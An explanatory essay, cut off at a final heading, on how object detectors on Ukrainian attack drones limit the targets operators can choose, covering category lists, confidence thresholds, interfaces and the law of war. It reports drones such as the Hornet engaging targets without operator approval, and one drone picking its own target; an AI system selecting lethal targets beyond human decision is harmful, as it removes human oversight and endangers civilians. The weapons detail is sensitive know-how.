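# How Object Detectors Limit the Targets a Weapon Operator Can Choose

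## How a detector turns a video frame into a list of targets

An object detector is software that marks objects in an image with a box, a category label and a confidence score. Some attack drones run a detector on their live video feed to draw boxes around vehicles and people, and the operator chooses which boxed object to strike. The boxes available at a given moment are called the candidate set.

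The candidate set can omit lawful targets and include things that nobody may attack. This matters because much of the debate over autonomous weapons is about whether a person selects the target, and an operator who picks a box is choosing from what software has already sorted. What the operator can pick depends on the categories the detector can recognize, the images it was trained on, the score a detection must reach, and whether the controls let the operator point at something that has no box.

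Most published research on detectors uses civilian images such as street scenes, fruit or medical video. Detectors get from frame to box in much the same way whatever the images show, so this research explains the mechanism well, but its error rates are of little use for predicting those of any particular weapon.

### From frame to boxes

Before training, the developers fix the category list, the set of labels that the detector can assign. Lists vary a lot in length. COCO, long the standard set of training images, has 80 categories, and the larger Objects365 has 365, according to the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025). VisDrone, a collection of drone footage from 14 Chinese cities, has ten, including car, van, bus, truck, pedestrian and person (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, *Vision Meets Drones*, 2018).

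People then draw a box around each object in the images that belongs to a listed category, and label it. The detector is a neural network, and training adjusts it until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones. Training also teaches it to ignore unlisted objects along with the background, as Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) note in *FindMeIfYouCan*.

The detector processes each video frame separately, and often starts by shrinking the frame to a fixed size. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a widely used family of detectors whose original version shrank every image to 448 by 448 pixels. A vehicle 60 pixels long in a frame 3,840 pixels wide would then be 7 pixels long. Later detectors often take larger images, but small and distant objects still lose detail in this step, before the detector scores anything.

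The detector then proposes regions that might hold an object. Older systems did this in a separate stage, generating about 2,000 candidate regions and then running a classifier on each, which took more than 40 seconds per image. YOLO does both in one pass. The 2015 version divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and proposed two boxes per cell, for a total of 98, at 45 frames per second. In exchange for this speed, each cell could predict only one category, a limitation Redmon and colleagues acknowledged. If the centres of a tank and a truck fell in the same cell, the network couldn't label both correctly. Detectors now typically output around 1,000 raw predictions per image, according to Montoya and colleagues.

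Each proposed region gets a score for each category. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the YOLO version:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{category} \mid \text{object}) \times P(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. The true box is unknown when the detector is in use, so the network estimates a single number, the box confidence, for the probability that a region contains an object multiplied by the IoU. Suppose the network gives a region a box confidence of 0.80 and a 0.89 probability that the object, if there is one, is a truck. The score for "truck" is then 0.80 × 0.89, or about 0.71.

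The truck's score of 0.71 is better treated as a ranking than as a 71% chance that the object is a truck. It would be a 71% chance only if someone had checked that 71% of the boxes with such scores are correct. *Zephyron* (2026), the design paper for a reconnaissance robot, does not assume this and proposes that check. Even as a ranking, the score may be badly wrong on single images. Among the worst cases in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) are a picture without any fire that scored 0.80 and a picture of a real fire that scored 0.00.

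The software next discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold, which removes most of them. Somebody has to choose this threshold, and a developer can change it in seconds without retraining the network. Several of the remaining boxes often land on the same vehicle. To remove these duplicates, a routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains. Some systems, including those studied in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025), remove duplicates before applying the threshold. The order makes no difference with the standard routine, because it only deletes a box in favour of one with a higher score. If two trucks stand so close together that their boxes overlap heavily, the routine may delete the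 box for one of them.

The screen then displays the remaining boxes. The process repeats on the next frame, so an object whose score varies around the threshold will gain and lose its box as the drone moves, unless other software smooths the results.

### Recall, precision and false detections

Recall and precision measure how well a detector does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of the relevant objects present that the detector marks, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. In tests, a box usually counts as right if it has the correct label and overlaps the human-drawn box with an IoU of at least 0.5. A false detection is a box around something that is not what its label says.

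*A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) ran several detectors on orchard photographs with a very low confidence threshold of 0.05. One of them, YOLO11n, boxed 1,465 apples correctly, missed 46 and drew 920 false boxes. Its recall, the share of apples it found, was therefore 97% (1,465 of 1,511), and its precision, the share of its boxes that were correct, was 61% (1,465 of 2,385). A higher threshold would have reduced the false boxes but missed more apples.

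Recall depends on which objects someone has decided to count as relevant. That decision is easy for the orchard. For a weapon, the relevant objects could be those in the detector's categories or those the operator may lawfully attack, and the two definitions can give very different recall.

### An invented frame

The following frame and its scores are made up and do not come from a fielded system such as the Avengers detector that Ukraine's military uses.

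A drone films a field beside a road. The detector's categories are tank, truck, car and person. One frame shows eleven things. Six are lawful targets: two tanks, three military trucks and a military generator. Four are protected: an ambulance, two cars with only civilians in them, and a soldier too badly wounded to fight. The last is a haystack.

| Object | Label | Score | Lawful target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
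| Tank in the open | tank | 0.91 | yes |
| Military truck | truck | 0.84 | yes |
| Ambulance | truck | 0.71 | no |
| Civilian car | car | 0.66 | no |
| Military truck | truck | 0.62 | yes |
| Civilian car | car | 0.52 | no |
| Military truck | truck | 0.47 | yes |
| Wounded soldier | person | 0.44 | no |
| Haystack | tank | 0.41 | no |
| Tank under netting | tank | 0.38 | yes |
| Military generator | none | none | yes |

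What the operator gets depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Boxes shown | Lawful targets (of 6) | Protected objects and persons | Haystack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 0.50 | 6 | 3 | 3 | no |
| 0.35 | 10 | 5 | 4 | yes |

At a threshold of 0.50, the operator sees six boxes, and half of them are on things that nobody may strike. Half of the lawful targets have no box. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall of lawful targets from three in six to five in six, but it also adds boxes on the wounded soldier and the haystack. Both score higher than the tank under the netting, so any threshold low enough to show the tank shows them too. The generator does not appear at any threshold.

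A developer who tested the detector on this frame would report a different result. Recall covers only the eight objects that have a category of their own: the two tanks, the three trucks, the two cars and the soldier. It leaves out the generator, which has no category. At a threshold of 0.35 the detector boxes all eight, so its recall is 100%. Its precision is 80%, since eight of the ten boxes have the right label, although only five of the ten are on lawful targets. Both figures are correct because the test measures whether the labels fit, and "car" and "person" do fit the cars and the soldier.

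### Why an object has no box, or the wrong one

The generator is missing because no label on the category list fits it. Training has taught the network to ignore such objects, and no threshold or controls menu can recover a detection that was never made. Detectors seem to miss unlisted objects more often than not. When Montoya and colleagues ran a detector trained on driving scenes on photographs of other things, 59% of the images in one set produced no box above the threshold. They also tested add-on methods meant to flag unlisted objects as unknown. These methods identified about 14% of the objects that looked like something on the list, and between 3% and 9% of those that looked like nothing on it.

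A category list can also lead a detector to mislabel an object, as happens with the ambulance. The list has no "ambulance", so the network assigns its confidence to the closest label, "truck". *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes how networks that must pick a known label for an unknown object often do so with high confidence. Montoya and colleagues found that unlisted objects resembling a listed category are easier to locate than other unlisted objects and more likely to receive that category's label. A detector might well label a generator on a trailer as a truck in another frame.

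Sometimes the mislabelling is deliberate. For *A Large Scale Urban Surveillance Video Dataset*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2019) told their annotators to mark ambulances as "van" and fire engines as "truck", the same category as lorries and pickups. These labels are sensible for counting traffic, but a detector trained on them would be scored as correct when it boxed a fire engine as a truck, and no test on that dataset would show a problem. In the invented frame, the ambulance's box counts as a false detection only if the labels put ambulances in a different category from trucks.

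In the VisDrone benchmark, someone who stands or walks is a "pedestrian" and anyone else is a "person", so a wounded man on the ground and a rifleman lying in ambush would both be labeled "person". Zhu and colleagues also left some rare vehicles, such as forklifts and tankers, out of the evaluation, so missing them doesn't lower a detector's score.

Training data is another limit. "Tank" is on the list, but the network scores the tank under the netting at 0.38 because it was trained on few netted tanks. It scores the haystack at 0.41 because it was trained on few haystacks that annotators left without a box. Training on more images of both could reverse the order of the scores, but adjusting the threshold cannot.

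Real datasets are very uneven across categories. The training part of *VisDrone-ReID* (2026), a set of drone footage for recognising the same object across images, has 2,995 different cars and 147 different trucks. In the surveillance video of Yin and colleagues, cars make up 40% of the boxes and trucks 0.57%. A single average over all categories can hide the effect on the rare ones, which is why *Zephyron* plans to keep results for each category separate. Yin and colleagues also ignored any object whose longest side stayed under 60 pixels throughout, because annotators could not mark such objects reliably in crowded scenes. That rule is reasonable for a fixed street camera, but most objects start out small in video from a drone that approaches from a distance.

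A detector can also have plenty of training data that doesn't match the scenes where it is used. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues tuned a detector's thresholds on images like those it was trained on, then tested it on a different driving dataset. At those thresholds, most of its errors were missed objects. A new season, landscape or kind of camouflage could plausibly cause a detector on a drone to miss objects too, and the operator would notice only that there were fewer boxes.

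The network located the remaining object, the truck, and labeled it correctly. The software discards the detection only because its score of 0.47 is below the 0.50 threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

Whoever sets a detector's confidence threshold has to weigh missed objects against false detections. *CAppleNet* (2026) describes this choice for a detector that finds the stem and base of apples on a sorting line. At a threshold of 0.60, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.80. At 0.70, recall fell to 0.69. The developers chose 0.15, below the customary default of 0.25, partly because accuracy was best there and partly because a missed stem spoils the sorting, while an occasional false detection does little harm.

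For a drone, it is harder to say whether a missed target or a false one is worse. One argument for a low threshold is that the operator checks the boxes before anything happens, and can reject a haystack but cannot pick a tank that the software has hidden. The argument for a high threshold is that the operator may have only seconds, a poor picture and no reason to doubt a box labelled "tank", so any wrong box could lead to a strike. I don't think we can settle this from the numbers, because it depends on how well operators reject wrong boxes.

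Research shows that no single threshold is right for all detectors. In *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a comparison of detectors that look for polyps in colonoscopy video, the RT-DETR detector had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.72 at a threshold of 0.20. At a threshold chosen for that model, precision rose to 0.58 and recall fell to 0.65. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that the threshold needed to catch every pedestrian in the foreground varied greatly even between training runs of the same design. Some detectors missed foreground pedestrians even at a threshold of 0.01. So a software update that retrains the network but keeps the same threshold can unintentionally change the candidate set.

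There are more disciplined ways to choose. Andéol and colleagues build on a method called conformal risk control, which works from a set of $n$ labelled images that played no part in training. The developer picks a tolerable average loss $\alpha$, for instance a missed share of 10%, and takes the strictest setting that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on image $i$ and $B$ is the largest loss possible on one image. With 200 images and $B = 1$, the average missed share on those images has to stay below about 9.6%. In return, the expected share on a new image is at most 10%.

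The guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same source as the 200 images, which is hard to ensure over a battlefield. The loss must also fall to zero at the most permissive setting. A loss that counted missed generators would never reach zero, because the detector does not output a box for a generator at any setting.

### Targets left out and wrong objects let in

These limits produce two kinds of error in the candidate set. An omission is a lawful target without a box. A wrong inclusion is a box on something that the operator may not strike or that is not a target at all. At a threshold of 0.50, the invented frame has three omissions (the netted tank, the truck at 0.47 and the generator) and three wrong inclusions (the ambulance and the two cars).

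Wrong inclusions cover more than false detections. The cars and the soldier are labeled correctly, and even a perfect detector with this category list would box them, so better training would not remove them. A designer could take "car" and "person" off the list, but soldiers ride in ordinary cars and fight on foot, so that change would replace some wrong inclusions with omissions.

When the detector wrongly includes an object, a careful operator can see its box on the screen and decline it. When the detector omits an object, no box appears, so the operator would have to notice the object unaided and then be able to do something about it.

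An operator with a free cursor can designate any part of the image, while a boxes-only interface limits them to what the detector has boxed. Attack drones in Ukraine differ in what their controls allow, and this difference changes the effect of every other setting.

In the same frame at 0.50, an operator with a free cursor can select any of the six lawful targets they spot, including the generator, though finding the ones the detector missed takes more attention and time. With a boxes-only interface, the operator cannot select the three missed targets in that frame, and can only choose one of the six boxes, wait for the picture to change, or break off.

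The boxes-only interface does have an advantage. At a threshold of 0.50, the wounded soldier has no box, so an operator cannot designate him for a strike, as they could with a free cursor. But he is protected only because his score happens to fall below that threshold. At 0.35 he has a box like the others, and the ambulance has one at both settings.

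## Free cursors and target boxes on Ukrainian attack drones

Many attack drones in Ukraine carry targeting software because of jamming. The radio link can break in the last seconds before impact, either because there is a jammer near the target or because the drone is flying close to the ground, and then the pilot can no longer steer. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability*, an analysis of early Ukrainian footage, describes two remedies. The autopilot can hold the last course, which may be enough to hit a parked vehicle, or the software can lock on to the target and follow it if it moves. Public accounts describe these locks in some detail but are vaguer about what the operator may lock on to, which matters most when the detector has missed something.

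### Four arrangements

With only a free cursor, the operator finds the target by eye and points at it, without a detector. Some drones may instead offer highlights over a free cursor, where the detector draws boxes and the operator can pick one or point elsewhere. With a boxes-only interface, the operator can only pick a box. Under machine choice, the software picks one of the detections and attacks it without an operator approving that object, though a person has still decided where to send the drone and which categories it may attack.

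Here is how the four arrangements compare in the invented frame of the field beside the road, at a threshold of 0.50:

| Arrangement | What happens to the generator | Lawful targets open to attack (of 6) | Protected objects and persons open to attack (of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free cursor alone | The operator can point at it | 6 | 4 |
| Highlights over a free cursor | The operator can point at it | 6 | 4 |
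| Boxes-only interface | The operator cannot designate it | 3 | 3 |
| Machine choice | The drone ignores it | 3 | 3 |

The figures of six generously assume that the operator notices everything in the field. The netted tank may be hard for a person to see too. The free cursor helps most with things like the generator, which a soldier recognises easily but the detector has no class for. Highlights speed up the search for everything else, but they may draw the operator's attention away from objects without boxes.

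An operator whose interface offers only boxes may still be able to hit a target the detector missed. Flying closer makes the object larger in the image, which may raise the score of the netted tank or the third truck above the threshold. This won't help with the generator unless the detector misclassifies it as a truck. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which is flown through its onboard camera, may also be able to fly into the target manually. That works only while the link holds, so a missed target beside a jammer is the hardest to hit.

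The best threshold also depends on how targets are chosen. If operators can choose only from boxes, a low threshold makes sense because they can reject a wrong box but cannot pick a target that has no box. This argument is weaker if operators can point at anything, and if the machine chooses, nobody rejects the wrong boxes. Suppose three drones reach the field in turn, and each attacks the highest-scoring tank or truck that the others haven't hit. They would hit the tank in the open (0.91), a military truck (0.84) and the ambulance (0.71).

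### Underdog and pixel lock

Underdog, a last-mile targeting module from the Ukrainian-Estonian company NORDA Dynamics, is the clearest example of a free cursor. The pilot puts a cursor on any part of the picture and engages pixel lock, and the drone follows that patch of the image to impact without further input. ITKeyMedia likewise reports that the pilot selects a target through the onboard camera and the module completes the approach. In a test that C. J. Chivers reported in the New York Times Magazine in December 2025, the pilot could even put the cursor on the pilot's own van.

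The module accepts a van as a target because it can follow a patch of pixels without identifying what they show. A basic tracker copies the area under the cursor, searches each new frame for the area most like the copy, and steers to keep it centred. None of these steps needs a category or a confidence score, so only the pilot's judgment limits which object in view becomes the target. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this targeting with the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera and says that the pilot can select "whatever object on the screen" while the video lasts.

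When a truck drives into shadow or behind trees, its pixels change and a pixel-lock tracker may lose it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes vision modules for FPV drones, addresses this with detectors, neural networks that recognise the target instead of following a set of pixels. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using its products had raised its hit rate from 20% to 80%. That is a preliminary figure from the seller, and nobody has published the trial behind it in enough detail to check.

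This kind of recognition presumably works best on objects the network was trained on. An operator might be free to point at a generator but get a weaker lock on it than on a truck. So the category list can affect which targets are practical to strike even with a free cursor.

The Fourth Law's own drone, the TFL-1, is harder to classify than Underdog. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that reporters watched in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot steered the drone with a control stick and selected a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The company says its software takes over for the last 500 metres.

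The head of the test team told NPR that humans select the target, and that the network had learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The car in the test fits that list, so the test would have looked the same whether the pilot could lock on to anything or only to what the network recognised. Trying to lock on to a tent or a stack of crates would have shown which was the case.

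Underdog may be changing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy* lists target recognition alongside terminal guidance among Underdog's functions. That could mean that boxes on the pilot's screen highlight targets while the pilot keeps a free cursor, or only that the lock holds despite shadows.

### Bumblebee's green squares

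Targeting on the Bumblebee, an FPV quadcopter, starts with the object detector. Chivers reported that the drone's software draws green squares on soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones, often before the pilot has seen them, and that a human must designate the target. The Bumblebee is made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ukraine's drone forces have received tens of thousands of the first version, according to a source close to the company quoted in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026).

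Underdog works in the opposite order. An Underdog pilot has to find something before the software gets involved, while a Bumblebee pilot may start from a square and decide whether the thing inside it is worth attacking. Starting from a square helps when the target is a few pixels wide and the battery is running down, but the software may have already sorted the scene before the pilot first looks at it.

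A square labelled "soldier" is safer to read as a square around a person until someone shows otherwise, and the pilot has to decide whether that person is a lawful target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Kyiv Independent that AI trained on Ukraine's mostly cheap, analogue drone footage can tell a tank from a human but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She was talking about Ukrainian drones, and Perennial Autonomy may have better data.

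It is not publicly known whether a Bumblebee pilot can designate something that has no box around it. Rozouvan's source said that the AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from". Taken literally, this means the pilot can choose only from the boxes. But a spokesperson might use the same words for a drone that has both boxes and a free cursor, since most pilots would pick from the boxes most of the time. Chivers's report that a human must designate the target is also consistent with both interfaces.

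Rozouvan's source said that Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee is "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous", because the company does not support fully autonomous selection or engagement of targets. The source is an interested party, and the statement covers only one product. Several accounts of the Hornet, which the company also makes, suggest that it does allow machine choice of targets.

### Green, purple and red boxes in the Azov footage

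OSINTUkraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) summarises the German newspaper Bild's analysis of strike videos published by Azov, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard. On the operator's screen, green boxes mark potential targets and purple boxes mark those the system has already recognised. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red. The system can follow several objects at once, and the operator can decide which matter most. A Ukrainian source involved in deploying such drones confirmed to Bild that the videos were authentic and said specialists prefer the term "advanced computer vision" to AI.

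Boxes appear in two colours before the operator approves a target, which suggests that one filter finds objects and another recognises them. The choice of targets depends heavily on which colours the operator can approve. Suppose, for illustration, that green requires a score of 0.35 and purple a score of 0.75. An operator who can approve any box would then have ten candidates in the invented frame, half of them wrong, while one who can approve only purple boxes would have two, both lawful. The published description of the colours is consistent with either rule, with or without a free cursor.

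The red box is also ambiguous. In Bild's account, it follows the operator's approval. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana about later Azov videos, describes a drone that spots a truck, marks it with a red square and dives. A viewer sees the square change but not what the operator does, so human and automatic approval may look identical. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment when France 24 asked about the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not respond.

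Azov publishes videos of successful strikes, mostly on trucks on open roads, which a detector should handle best. A video of a strike on something without a box would be good evidence that operators can choose targets the detector hasn't marked. The absence of such videos is weak evidence that they cannot, because a unit has little reason to publicize what its software misses.

### The Hornet, with and without an operator

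Bild's account of the coloured boxes, as OSINTUkraine relays it, does not name the drone. Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* relays another Bild article, published in April 2026, which describes a similar sequence on the Hornet, in which the software highlights objects, an operator approves selected ones, and the drone strikes. The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone, made mostly of moulded foam, that Ukrainian units use against supply trucks far behind the front. Khomenko reports strikes up to 65 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, with the operator controlling the drone through a Starlink satellite connection.

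Reporter Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew from the Omega special forces. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* describes how, once someone has spotted a military target, the operator issues a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The drone then locks on and guides itself to impact, even if the driver speeds up or swerves. The cursor appears to be free, but operators can also use a cursor to select a target box, and there may well have been a box around the vehicle.

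Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, adds that the operator sees prompts naming the types of target that the drone has detected and decides which to attack. He relied on Russian studies of debris and on open media reports to avoid giving Russia new information, which makes him a better source on the drone's cameras and antennas than on what appears on a Ukrainian screen. Together, these accounts indicate that an operator controls the Hornet's targeting, but they don't establish whether the operator can move a cursor freely, with detected objects highlighted, or can select only from the detector's boxes.

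According to Shumlianskyi, the Hornet's cameras can acquire a target from an average distance of 300 to 500 metres, and the drone can reach 200 kilometres per hour in its dive. At that speed, it covers that distance in five to nine seconds. An operator who has approved the wrong box has at most that long to notice, and public accounts do not establish whether the operator can call off the dive.

He also mentions cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry. He takes this as a sign that its priority targets may include mobile fire teams, the small groups that shoot at drones. An operator could have switched the target, which would be unremarkable. If the software switched it, the operator's choice of a truck didn't determine who was hit.

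Other sources say plainly that the Hornet can work alone. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer responsible for Azov's drones said in 2026 that the AI on Hornet and Darts, another fixed-wing attack drone, can recognise a target's type and engage it without the operator. Intelligence identifies which types of vehicle to look for, and Azov then sends the drones to a section of road in what he called hunting mode. He said a person usually makes the decision in the final phase, because "we do not want to over rely on the artificial intelligence". The whole process could run without a person if necessary, he said, but the corps' policy is that only the operator decides.

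So a single aircraft can fall under two of the four arrangements, and orders determine which one applies. This matters for classifying weapons by their design, because inspecting a captured Hornet could show that machine choice is possible but not whether anyone used it on a particular day.

*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes involved AI guidance and targeting. That description covers both an operator who approves a box and lets the drone complete the attack, and a drone that finds a truck by itself, so the share of strikes without human approval could be close to zero or substantial.

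### The final decision, according to the ministry

Ukraine's official position is that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons*, an undated overview of more than 70 AI systems in use. The overview also describes drones that lock on to a target and continue after jamming has cut the link. The two statements are consistent if the operator chooses the target first. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes such a strike by the Khartiia Brigade, in which the drone stayed locked on to a vehicle despite a patchy connection. Frontliner's *AI soldier* also describes the soldier selecting the target on a tablet and deciding whether to engage, with the software taking over when the drone comes within range of jammers.

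The ministry's description of its longer-range strikes is harder to reconcile with that position. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that, according to the ministry, an operator flies the drone until it reaches a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The software analyses the video, automatically places a tracking marker on a target it recognises as valid, and steers the drone into its final dive. The ministry also says the system can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. The described sequence includes no step at which an operator approves the marker.

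The ministry may have left that step out because it was explaining the technology, or it may count the choice of the grid as a "final decision". A later statement suggests the broader meaning. In September 2026, the ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology, according to *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, a Hindustan Times article about a Russian strike. A commander who sends a drone to hunt along a road has made that decision, whatever the drone then hits. An operator who approves one truck as the target has made a much more specific decision. The ministry's phrase "final decision on target selection" properly describes only the operator's decision.

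An operator who designates a truck before the video link fails has chosen that truck, even if the drone hits it after the link is lost. But Chivers also found that some drones can identify targets without the link. If such a drone attacks something it first identified after the link failed, no operator can have approved that target, because no one could see it. The software could also use this ability just to find the operator's chosen truck again. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, told France 24 that the Hornet can select its target without a connection to the pilot, though he too said the exact role of AI in the drone was unclear.

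If the pilot loses the link before designating the generator that the detector missed, the drone can attack only objects its detector boxes. Under all four arrangements, it then either attacks one of its own detections or attacks nothing. Public accounts do not establish which of these each unit sets in advance.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study, found that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. Sergey Sumlenny, who directs a research centre in Berlin, told Bild that units were not flying fully automatic strike missions because the front line was too chaotic and the drones might hit friendly equipment. That risk is lower on a supply road 100 kilometres behind the Russian lines, where there is little friendly equipment. Civilian traffic is the greater concern there, and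 a detector that labels vehicles only as "truck" cannot distinguish civilian trucks from military ones.

The pressure to remove the human decision comes from numbers and speed. The Azov officer said that letting the AI run the whole process allows his unit to launch several drones at once, whereas a person who has to look at each box can watch only so many screens. Azhnyuk told NPR that Russian systems could decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes or longer. Frontliner observes that leaving the final decision to a human is gradually beginning to change. A drone like the Hornet would need no new hardware to make that change.

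## Category lists: the ZIR drone module and the Zaporizhzhia strike

ZIR is an add-on module for Ukrainian FPV drones. Its developer described its category list to a reporter, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones* gives the categories as infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. Militarnyi names eight categories but counts seven. This may be a miscount, or two of the names, such as tanks and armoured vehicles, may share a label.

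The module has its own camera, plugs into the flight controller of any FPV drone and costs about $50 more than ordinary homing. In the November 2024 interview, the developer said it could find vehicles hidden in woodland and recognise targets at 150 to 800 metres, depending on their type. People are presumably recognised only near 150 metres, since they fill the fewest pixels. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 150 metres in about five seconds, which leaves an operator little time to judge whether the person in a bounding box is a lawful target. The price and range figures come from the seller, and nobody seems to have published a test of the module.

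The developer also gave a range of up to 1,000 metres for acquiring a target. If "acquiring" means locking on, the module can lock on to an object from further away than it can recognise one, so the operator must have some way to select objects that the detector has not drawn a box around. But the developer may have meant something else by "acquiring".

Accounts also differ on who picks the target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* reported, from the Militarnyi interview, that the module tracks several objects at once and the operator selects which to engage. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets* (2024) quotes the developer as saying that the system can "select the priority one to hit". If that quotation is literal, ZIR can also choose a target itself from the same eight categories.

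In 2024 the developers still planned to improve the module's accuracy and then have the Ministry of Defence codify it, which would let the ministry buy it. Neither the developers nor the ministry seems to have said publicly whether that happened, and press coverage of ZIR appears to stop in November 2024. UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets* reported in August 2026 that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, and that the Brave1 Market, an online marketplace for military technology, carries 46 AI products, including target-recognition modules.

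The ministry did certify The Fourth Law's TFL-1, which about 20 brigades were using when RBC-Ukraine described it. The module has a green mode for manual tracking, a red mode for AI targeting and a blue mode with a neural network for armoured targets. The green mode suggests that a pilot can track something the detector doesn't recognise, which was unclear from the test NPR watched. An engineer told RBC-Ukraine that confident recognition of troops on foot is "extremely difficult" without advanced optics. The categories that the TFL-1's test chief named to NPR didn't include people either, so "infantry" is the most doubtful entry on ZIR's list.

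### What a camera sees and what the law asks

A detector sorts objects by how they look, but the law of war uses other criteria. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targeting, allows an attack on an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Shape is a good guide only to an object's nature. A howitzer looks like a weapon, but a van carrying shells is a target because of its use, and it looks the same as a van carrying bread.

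*Targeting people*, Maya Brehm's 2019 policy note for the British organisation Article 36, sets out the rules on whom attackers may target. They may target members of a state's armed forces and members of armed groups who have a continuous combat role. Everyone else is a civilian, and attackers may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must also spare anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are captured, defenceless from wounds or sickness, or clearly trying to surrender. If in doubt, attackers must presume that the law protects the person. The Geneva Conventions also protect military medics, even though medics wear the same uniform as the soldiers around them.

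The table sets ZIR's categories against these rules, with examples that are mine rather than the developer's.

| ZIR category | A lawful target | A similar-looking object or person that the law protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infantry | A soldier in a firing position | A medic, a wounded soldier, a soldier surrendering |
| Cars | A car taking troops to the front | A family's car |
| Minivans | A van delivering ammunition | A van evacuating the wounded |
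| Trucks | An army supply truck | A grain lorry |
| Armoured vehicles | A troop carrier | An armoured ambulance |
| Air defence systems, artillery, tanks | Almost any in enemy service | A museum piece, and little else |

The last row comes close to a legal category. The labels in the other rows don't settle the legal question, so the operator has to answer it from the picture and whatever else they know.

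The network learns "infantry" from pictures of soldiers, and if those pictures come from the front line, it may have seen few civilians. A farmer crossing a field could then resemble "infantry" more than anything else on the list. Like the Bumblebee's squares, the label cannot establish anyone's status, even though it is a military word. Brehm argues that even detecting a firearm would not make the person holding it a valid target, and that data on clothing, gestures and location would not settle whether someone is one.

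A developer could add labels for protected things, such as "ambulance", and have the software refuse to offer them as targets. Richard Moyes mostly argues against this in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper also for Article 36. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. He also worries that the idea reverses the burden of proof. The law presumes that an object is civilian until there is evidence that it isn't, but software that spares only what it recognises as protected leaves civilians to identify themselves.

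His objection is most convincing for a weapon that attacks without an operator. When an operator picks from boxes, hiding clearly marked ambulances seems to be an improvement, as long as nobody assumes the remaining boxes are cleared for attack.

### What the list cannot offer

ZIR's list does not include antennas, jammers, or generators like the one in the invented frame. An antenna can matter more than a truck because it may show where a drone crew is working. With a boxes-only interface, the operator could attack a truck carrying a jammer, but not a jammer on a tripod.

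Some of these gaps are easy to close. With enough pictures, a developer could probably train a detector to recognise antennas. Objects that are targets only because of their location or use are harder to cover. A farmhouse becomes a lawful target when a headquarters moves in, but the only visual category that would cover it is "building", which would put a box around every house in the village. In these cases, a longer list would make the detector miss fewer targets but also mark objects that are not targets.

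### Who writes the list, and when

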